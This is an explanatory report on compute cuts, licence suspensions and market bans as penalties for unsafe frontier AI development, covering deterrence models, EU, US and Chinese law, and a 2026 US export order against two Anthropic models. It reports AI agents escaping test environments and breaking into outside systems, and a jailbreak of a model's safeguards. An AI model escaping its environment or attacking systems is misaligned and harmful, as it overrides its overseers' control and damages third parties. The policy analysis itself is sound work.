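# Resource-based penalties for unsafe AI development: compute cuts, licences and market access

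## What is a resource-based penalty, and how does it differ from a fine?

A resource-based penalty takes away something a company needs to compete, either instead of money or in addition to it. In artificial intelligence (AI), a regulator might reduce the number of chips a developer may use, suspend its permission to release a model, or close a market to it. A fine takes only money, and the company decides which parts of its business absorb the loss. Proposals for resource-based penalties mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They aim to prevent corner-cutting, which means skipping or weakening safety work to move faster or spend less.

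### What a frontier developer needs

A developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) notes that the word can mean either the hardware or the number of calculations that went into a model. Compute is the easiest of these inputs to take away. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons: large clusters of chips are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, anyone can count them, and very few firms make them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so confiscating them would achieve little.

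Compute is also in short supply. Anthropic told investors in its November 2026 filing to go public that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). In one quarter it secured $5 billion of short-term capacity, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) notes. A developer that runs short can limit usage, temporarily turn new customers away or pay more elsewhere, an analyst says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

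A company's access to customers and its access to capital are linked. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, against spending commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all of them for compute. It can meet those commitments only if sales keep growing or investors keep funding it, and an order that shut it out of a large market would put both in doubt. Permission is any approval the law requires before a company may train or sell a model, so a regulator can withdraw it only where the law requires it.

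### Why cutting corners can pay

Safety work takes money and time, and in a race the time may matter more. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a mathematical game in which developers choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Safe developers pay a cost at every step and advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and advance faster, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains.

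Suppose two developers are racing for a prize worth $10 billion, and safety work costs $0.5 billion. If both do the work, each has an even chance of winning and averages $4.5 billion after costs. If only one skips it, that developer wins the prize but has a one-in-five chance of losing everything in a disaster. It averages $8 billion, while its careful rival loses $0.5 billion. If both skip it, each averages $4 billion. Each developer does better by skipping, whatever its rival does, yet both do worse when both skip than when both do the work. These figures leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

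Developers have commercial reasons to make their products safe, but these are weaker for rare catastrophes than for everyday faults. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition pushes firms to fix frequent faults, such as chatbots that state falsehoods as fact, because customers notice them. A firm that spends heavily on preventing a rare catastrophe gains no dependable advantage over one that doesn't. Trout adds that managers at many start-ups see falling behind rivals as a much greater threat to survival than any lawsuit. Trout works for an AI insurance company and is making the case for compulsory insurance, and the evidence of neglect consists largely of news reports about rushed tests and a survey of researchers' opinions. But the incentive to neglect rare catastrophes follows from the structure of the race, whether or not any particular company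 has given in to it.

### Six things a regulator can take

Resource-based penalties differ most usefully by what the developer loses.

| What the developer loses | What an order might look like | Where the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Existing compute | Switch off a tenth of its chips for a year | Customers or research, at once |
| Growth in compute | No new chips or rentals for six months | The next generation of models |
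| A favourable compute price | End of a subsidy or of cheap access to public data centres | Money, rising with the amount of compute used |
| A licence | Suspension of permission to train or release a model | Time, and sales of that model |
| A market | No sales in one country or one industry | Revenue from those buyers |
| Government contracts | Exclusion from public purchasing | Revenue, and perhaps standing with other buyers |

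The top two rows are compute cuts, which reduce the compute a developer may hold, buy, rent or use. A freeze on growth is gentler because existing customers keep their service, and it may be easier to administer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar measure, under which governments would let companies accumulate large concentrations of advanced chips only if they submitted to oversight.

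The resource-based penalty closest to a fine is a higher price for compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers using the price of compute to make an AI race safer. The difficulty it describes is that the same chips are used for both safety work and capability research (work that makes models more powerful). Rewarding careful developers with cheap compute can therefore speed up the race.

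Market-access restrictions, which bar a model or company from some market, have the weakness that they let the developer keep all its chips. A developer that already has more customers than it can serve could use the freed compute for buyers elsewhere or for capability research, and lose much less than its sales in the closed market would suggest.

Most of these measures can slow a developer down. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models punishment as a forced reduction in an unsafe developer's speed. In the model, even fairly inefficient punishment reduced unsafe behaviour. Highly efficient punishment went too far, suppressing fast development where the risk was small compared with the speed gained. The punishers are rival developers in an idealised race, so the result supports the mechanism but is little evidence of how a government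 would use it.

### The expected penalty

The usual way to judge whether a threat deters comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who treated an offence as a gamble. Let $Y$ be the offender's income from the offence, $f$ the punishment, $p$ the probability of punishment, and $U$ the value the offender places on an outcome. The offence is then worth

$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y).$$

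For an offender who cares only about averages, this comes to $Y - pf$. The term $pf$ is the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by the size of the loss. The threat deters if $pf$ exceeds what the offender gains by breaking the rule. Whether a higher $p$ works better than an equally large rise in $f$ depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Becker meant $f$ to be the money equivalent of any punishment, including prison, so a compute cut fits the formula once someone can put a price on it.

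In the race above, skipping safety work against a careful rival raises a developer's average result from $4.5 billion to $8 billion, a gain of $3.5 billion. If the regulator catches one breach in ten and fines the developer $2 billion, the expected penalty is $200 million, so the developer skips the work. To prevent this, the fine would have to exceed $35 billion, or $7 billion if the regulator caught half of all breaches. A $2 billion fine would not deter the developer even if the regulator caught every breach.

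### Where fines fail

A rich developer can treat a fine as a cost of business. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is about $184 million a day, so a $200 million fine would equal a little over a day's revenue. Lawmakers often tie fines to revenue for this reason. The European Union's AI Act sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue for the practices it bans outright. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) lists this ceiling among the reasons firms try to satisfy the letter of the law. Seven per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be $2.3 billion, which is less than 2% of its cash and short-term investments.

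Fines can deter the rich if they are large enough relative to the gain from the offence, and a legislature could in principle set them that high. Becker answered the complaint that fines let people buy offences by arguing that every punishment is a price, and that six months in jail is a price in other units. By that reasoning, a compute cut is a price too. Economists disagree about whether the offender's wealth should affect the size of a fine. Becker would base it on the harm done and the cost of catching offenders, whatever the offender's income. Friedman (1981) concluded that for many crimes an efficient punishment does vary with income, but found it hard to say whether the rich should pay more or less.

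A poor developer poses the opposite problem, because it cannot pay. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000. That person will act as if the liability were $30,000, since nobody can collect the rest. In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care $x$, and the probability of an accident $p(x)$ falls as care rises. The socially best level of care minimises $x + p(x)\ell$, where $\ell$ is the harm. An injurer who must pay for any accident, but whose assets $y$ are smaller than the harm, in effect weighs the cost of care against $p(x)y$. It therefore takes too little care, or none if it has very few assets.

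Shavell also finds that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer who took proper care owes nothing. Because taking care removes all liability, an injurer may do so even if its assets are somewhat less than the harm. Penalties for corner-cutting resemble this rule, since a developer that does the safety work pays nothing. A fine can therefore be useful even if it is smaller than the full harm of a catastrophe, but it must be collectable.

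Which developers are judgment-proof changes quickly. Using finances from mid-2025, Trout judged that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt several start-ups but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Anthropic was a possible exception among the start-ups, if investors stayed calm; a little over a year later, its cash and short-term investments were more than six times that sum. Trout was somewhat surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main distortion. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in reserve, because they are trying to win a race. This is an appeal to intuition, but it suggests that a resource-based penalty can threaten a developer's chance of winning that race in a way that a modest fine cannot.

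### Losing time instead of money

In the race example, if the regulator catches a developer, that developer could lose its place and with it the prize. Against a careful rival, this threat deters once the chance of detection passes about 44%, which makes it equivalent to a fine of $8 billion. If the prize grows to $100 billion, a fine would have to rise to about $70 billion to deter at the same chance of detection. The threat of losing the race needs no adjustment, because the penalty grows with the prize, and it now deters once the chance of detection passes about 38%. This assumes that the regulator acts before the race is over and that the penalty is severe enough to decide it. A small compute cut might not meet either condition.

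Becker noticed the same property in prison sentences, which make people lose more if they could earn more outside. Likewise, a month without some of its chips hurts a developer more if it would have gained more from using them. Making up the lost time is also hard when suppliers have sold their computing capacity a year or more ahead. A developer with no cash to pay a fine may still have a training run or a licence to lose, although either kind of penalty does little to deter one that expects to go bankrupt anyway.

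The best argument against resource-based penalties also comes from Becker's framework. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, so society loses nothing apart from collection costs, and Becker recommends fines wherever they are feasible. Prison destroys value, and so does an order that leaves chips idle and cuts off service to customers who did nothing wrong. A regulator could reduce the waste by letting other firms use the chips. The case for resource-based penalties is therefore strongest where a fine large enough to deter could not be collected or would be politically impossible, and weak where an ordinary fine would be enough.

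### Deterrence, incapacitation and prevention

A penalty can prevent a breach by deterrence, because developers expect to be punished, or by incapacitation, because it removes the means to commit the breach. Becker mentions in passing that replacing a fine with imprisonment tends to reduce offences for a time, because people cannot commit them while in prison. A measure incapacitates if it would still work on a developer who did not know about it in advance. Switching off all of a developer's chips would meet this test. A 10% compute cut would hardly incapacitate anyone, since a company can train a dangerous model on the other 90%, so nearly all of the cut's value is as a deterrent.

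Not every loss of compute or permission is a punishment. A penalty requires a finding that the developer broke a rule, and its size should reflect what the developer did, whereas a preventive restriction requires only a danger. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states would prohibit all training above a set amount of compute, so a developer could lose its largest projects without having done anything wrong. Belfield separates the two, saying that the regulator should halt a training run that breaks the rules and may also sanction the company and the data centre, depending on their culpability.

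A condition of entry applies to everyone before they begin. Shavell (1986) proposes safety rules and minimum assets as preconditions for a risky activity, among other remedies for the judgment-proof problem, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines the financial conditions. Entry conditions can be crude. If a chemical plant might cause millions of dollars of damage but the expected loss is only $100,000, a requirement to hold $2 million shuts out firms that have less but would have paid the expected cost. How well safety rules work depends on how well the regulator can write them. A compute threshold need not restrict anything, and Pistillo and colleagues recommend it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

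These distinctions matter because a penalty deters developers from cutting corners on safety only if those who do so end up worse off than those who don't. A restriction that applies equally to both groups does not deter, however severe it is.

### Three invented cases

A developer reports that its new model passed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, but nobody ran the test. When the regulator finds out, it cuts the developer's compute by 10% for a year. The cut punishes a past breach and works almost entirely by deterrence. Its severity depends on whether the developer is allowed to replace the lost compute. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a company of that size would spend roughly $1 billion a quarter to replace a tenth of it at average prices, and more on the short-term market. If it could rent substitutes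 freely, the cut would amount to a fine of that size. If it could not, and sales fell in step with compute, it would lose about $1.7 billion of revenue a quarter. Either way, the untested model stays on sale unless the regulator issues a separate preventive order.

In another case, the law forbids the release of any frontier model until it passes independent tests, and a developer waits three months for its results. Belfield calls this a release gate. It is a condition of entry and nobody is at fault, though the delay may cost as much as a heavy fine. It still gives developers some reason to take care, because those that do their safety work early are likely to pass sooner. If the regulator added three more months because the developer had lied in a previous application, those extra months would be a penalty.

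Finally, a government might ban the export of advanced chips to a rival country. Developers there would lose compute, perhaps a great deal of it, regardless of how careful they were, and they could not regain it by improving safety. The ban may partly incapacitate them, but its purpose is strategic advantage, and it does not work as a penalty for corner-cutting. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would instead allow imports only to states whose regulation of frontier AI an international agency had certified, so a government could regain access by changing its rules.

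## Which of these penalties can governments impose today?

The European Union can bar an AI model from its market, and China can block one before its public release. California and New York have laws for frontier developers, but these rely on fines too small to matter much to such companies. The four jurisdictions' laws also differ in whether a developer must have done something wrong before it loses anything, which affects how well they deter.

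### The EU's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to use its AI Office to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out providers' duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control. The Act calls these "systemic risks" and presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

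Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the rules apply wherever the provider is based. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Enforcement normally starts with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may ask a provider for its documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

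If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also test an advanced model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, a procedural regulation from July 2026, the Commission may demand the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It may also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers do.

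Article 93 contains the market-access restriction. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider do any of three things:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if testing has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same meanings presumably carry over to models. Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall also means getting the product back from customers who already have it, or disabling it. For a model that customers use over the internet, either would mean cutting off European accounts. Neither would do much about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

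Oddly, the article allows the Commission to request better safeguards only after a worrying test result, but sets no condition on requesting withdrawal beyond "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect strong evidence before accepting a withdrawal, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. But the Commission does not have to find that the provider broke a rule, so withdrawal is legally a preventive restriction, even if careless developers are the most likely to face it.

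Fines under Article 101 are penalties in the strict sense. To impose one, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach. The ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling covers refusing information, giving misleading answers, denying testers access and ignoring a request under Article 93. This helps deterrence, because a developer cannot hide a serious breach by accepting a small fine for obstruction. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

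### Is a recall only as strong as the fine behind it?

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" a withdrawal, and the sanction the Act provides for refusing is a fine. Suppose a developer earns revenue $R$ a year, a share $s$ of it in the EU, and faces a withdrawal lasting $t$ years. If it cannot replace the lost sales, the withdrawal costs it $stR$ in revenue, while the fine for refusing is at most $0.03R$. Withdrawal is the more expensive of the two whenever

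$$st > 0.03.$$

If the EU provided a fifth of sales (an invented figure), that point would come after about 55 days. A developer that cared only about money and expected a longer withdrawal would do better to refuse and pay.

Growth weakens the fine further because the ceiling depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which in EU competition law means the year before the decision. In the third quarter of 2025 Anthropic's revenue was roughly $1.4 billion, about a twelfth of what it was a year later. If every quarter of 2025 had matched the third, a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $170 million, which is less than one day of the company's recent revenue. A decision in 2027 would use 2026 turnover, and 3% of turnover from the first nine months alone is about $1 billion. The Commission can therefore raise the ceiling considerably by waiting, while the company keeps growing.

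Open defiance is less attractive than this arithmetic alone would make it. A developer short of compute could sell the capacity freed by withdrawal to customers elsewhere, so withdrawing would cost it less than $stR$. The Commission could treat continued refusal as a further breach and fine the developer again, although Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments without setting any. European businesses would hesitate to keep building on a model that the Commission wanted off the market.

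The procedural regulation gives the Commission a firmer power. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. This is the closest thing in EU law to a quick resource-based penalty, although its purpose is to prevent damage. A provider might challenge it by arguing that the Commission cannot create so strong a power in a regulation about procedure. That argument isn't frivolous, because the regulation rests on two articles of the Act that let the Commission settle how it conducts evaluations and fining cases.

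### The first uses in 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, published that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which also mentions the post.

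In its requests about safety, the AI Office asked how providers protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them and how providers monitor them after release. It also sent requests about copyright and transparency to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks. Mondaq puts their number at more than 30. Mätzler notes that each request was titled "Simple request for information". Companies may leave simple requests about some other AI products unanswered, but Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to reply.

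The requests followed incidents over the summer. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. When a journalist asked the Commission about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents on 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

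Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, and considers one unlikely. But Cornelißen advises European companies to list a model's availability in the EU as a project risk and to rehearse switching to another supplier. If many did so, the threat would somewhat reduce customers' loyalty to developers even if no recall were ordered. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not depend entirely on what providers told it (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

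In October, Virkkunen told dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests and replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, it had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model or restricted any model.

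The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The breakouts happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not cover the testing phase, but said they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg of another possible argument, that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks properly.

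Under the official's reading, a developer would be punished for careless testing only if it led to damage in Europe. That gives developers a weak incentive to prevent rare catastrophes, because they can be careless for years before anything goes wrong. The argument about risk assessment would allow the Commission to act on the carelessness itself, which would give developers a better incentive.

The EU's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, suggests that a case would take time. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Within a year, a frontier developer may have replaced the model in question. Interim measures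 could be faster, but the Commission has yet to use them against a model provider. It would also have to deal with threats of American trade retaliation.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days.

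A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Anthropic has recently taken in about that much revenue every eight minutes. In the earlier example of a two-company race, a company gained $3.5 billion by skipping safety work against a careful rival. The attorney general would have to prove 3,500 separate violations, and win the maximum penalty for each, to cancel that gain.

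The framework rule also gives cautious legal departments a reason to prefer vague promises, because each developer writes its own framework and is fined for breaking it. Since the frameworks are published, employees, journalists and investors can still compare what a company promised with what it did, and a public breach might hurt a developer more than the fine.

SB 53 does not let the state block a release, withdraw a model or restrict a company's use of chips. California's general unfair competition law lets courts forbid unlawful business practices, and a prosecutor might try to use it against a developer that broke SB 53. But if a company missed the deadline for an incident report, a judge would be more likely to order it to file the report than to take the model off sale.

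California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have let the attorney general ask a court to halt violations. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for a repeat violation.

New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have to report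 safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York cannot yet fine anyone under it.

### Registration in China

China comes closest to requiring a licence to release a model. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. They require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it launches a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, handles the registration. Companies cannot legally offer an unregistered model to the Chinese public, so the regulator can delay a release by withholding approval.

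If a provider breaks the rules after release, the authorities can warn it and order corrections. They can suspend the service if the violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. The country's Cybersecurity Law goes further and allows regulators to impose resource-based penalties by temporarily closing a business or revoking its licence to operate.

However, they mostly punish something other than cutting corners on catastrophic risk. The technical standard behind the assessment, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, focuses on what a model writes. Companies draw test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The risks the standard lists include content that undermines the state, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A developer could therefore pass with a model that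 was good at designing weapons, or fail because a harmless model discussed politics too freely.

The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer can train as large a model as its chips allow and use it internally without registering. The registration rule shows that a government can enforce a permission requirement for model releases in a large and competitive AI industry. It is poor evidence on whether the threat of losing permission makes developers more careful about dangerous capabilities, because the regulator has mainly been checking for something else.

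### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no federal law requiring licences for frontier models. Several bills would add stronger powers, but none of those below is law. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

A bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Such an order would incapacitate as well as deter, but how well it deterred would depend on what triggers it. If the department could order a shutdown because a model was dangerous, however careful its developer had been, a careful developer with a powerful model might be as exposed as a careless one and would have less reason to pay for safety work.

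The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI systems that far exceed human abilities. It includes a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company or revoking its charter. No fine could match that loss, and even a small chance of it might worry a board. But a company that has already violated the ban, and believes that the government knows, has nothing more to lose by continuing, whereas a graduated penalty would leave it a reason to stop.

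A data centre moratorium bill would limit compute growth for careful and careless companies alike, so it would slow the industry without deterring corner-cutting. Companies that already own large data centres would probably gain an advantage over newer rivals.

### Could a regulator cut a domestic developer's compute?

None of the laws now in force in the EU, California or China gives a regulator an explicit power to reduce a domestic developer's compute because it neglected safety. New York's act, which takes effect in January, will not change that. If the EU ordered a provider to withdraw a model from the market, the provider would keep all its chips. The Commission can access hosting infrastructure to inspect a model, but not to switch machines off. In China, revoking a company's business licence would end its use of compute along with the rest of its business, which is too broad a penalty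 for most breaches.

Governments have power over compute for reasons other than penalising unsafe AI development. US export rules restrict which foreign buyers can obtain advanced chips. A 2025 Texas law requires some large new electricity users, including data centres, to cut their consumption when the grid is close to failure. The US order of June 2026 restricted access to two of Anthropic's models but did not take away the company's chips.

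EU law may offer an indirect way to limit training or compute. Article 93 does not define the "mitigation measures" that the Commission can request after a worrying evaluation, and a limit on further training might count as one. The Commission would have to show that the limit addressed the risk it had identified, and the developer would surely contest it. The article also lets a developer offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding. A developer facing the loss of the European market might offer to pause a training run or cap the compute it uses for capability research. If it later broke that commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

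## What happened when the US government restricted a developer's models and contracts?

In 2026 the US government, which had no licensing law to rely on, used export-control law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks, and procurement law to shut the company out of defence work. Officials did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a safety rule in either case, but both cases are useful evidence of how a frontier developer responds when it suddenly loses customers or permission to sell its models, and of what its rivals could learn from watching.

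### The June directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public with safeguards that block dangerous requests, especially requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations, which use it to find and fix security flaws.

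Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even if nothing crosses a border. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers could still use its older models.

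Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule that lets the Commerce Department tell an individual company that it needs a licence, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes the result as the withdrawal of a technology worldwide through a secret letter. It treats the question of whether an AI provider "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply as unsettled. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers.

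Export law was also poorly suited to the danger, because it applies only to foreigners, and an American criminal can get round a model's safeguards as easily as a foreign one. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

### What the government was worried about

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters, which saw the letter. He gave no technical details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards.

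Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reported that the administration did not comment publicly on its reasons at the time.

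There is still a reasonable case for the order. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards, so a way around them might expose much more than the first report suggests. An official who has just heard of a bypass cannot know how serious it is, and a few weeks' pause in access is much easier to reverse than a successful cyberattack. But this reasoning fits Fable better than Mythos, because Anthropic had chosen the organisations that used Mythos and they did not need a bypass.

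Critics objected mainly to the process. No published rule set out how hard a model's safeguards must be to bypass, or which tests a developer had to pass. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. It also warned that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer, since nobody yet knows how to build a model that resists all of them.

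### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place to keep the model out of the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that he withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

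By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work, and Fable passes those requests to an older model. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

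Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- officials would get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and could test the safeguards before release;
- the company would quickly tell the government about serious bypasses;
- it would give staff and some of its compute to joint security research;
- it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

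It described these as a mixture of existing work and its own proposals. Neither side called them conditions for lifting the order, although a company negotiating for the return of its newest product would find it hard to offer nothing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

Another consequence, which may matter more in the long run, is that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A government could base a published threshold on this scale, although the companies drafting the scale are among those the threshold would bind. By Anthropic's account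 of the tests, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure.

### What the suspension cost

Anthropic has given no figure for the financial effect. In its prospectus for going public, the company lists the episode as a business risk and warns that similar actions could follow, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, estimated the effect on the planned share sale. Once the controls ended, the firm's pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's value recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These estimates come from a single forecaster, and they place most of the damage in the pessimistic scenarios.

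The direct loss was probably small. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and they still had the older models. Anthropic could also use the chips that had run Fable to serve those models. A six-month suspension would have caused a larger loss, because rivals would have had time to release something better.

### Did the order punish unsafe conduct?

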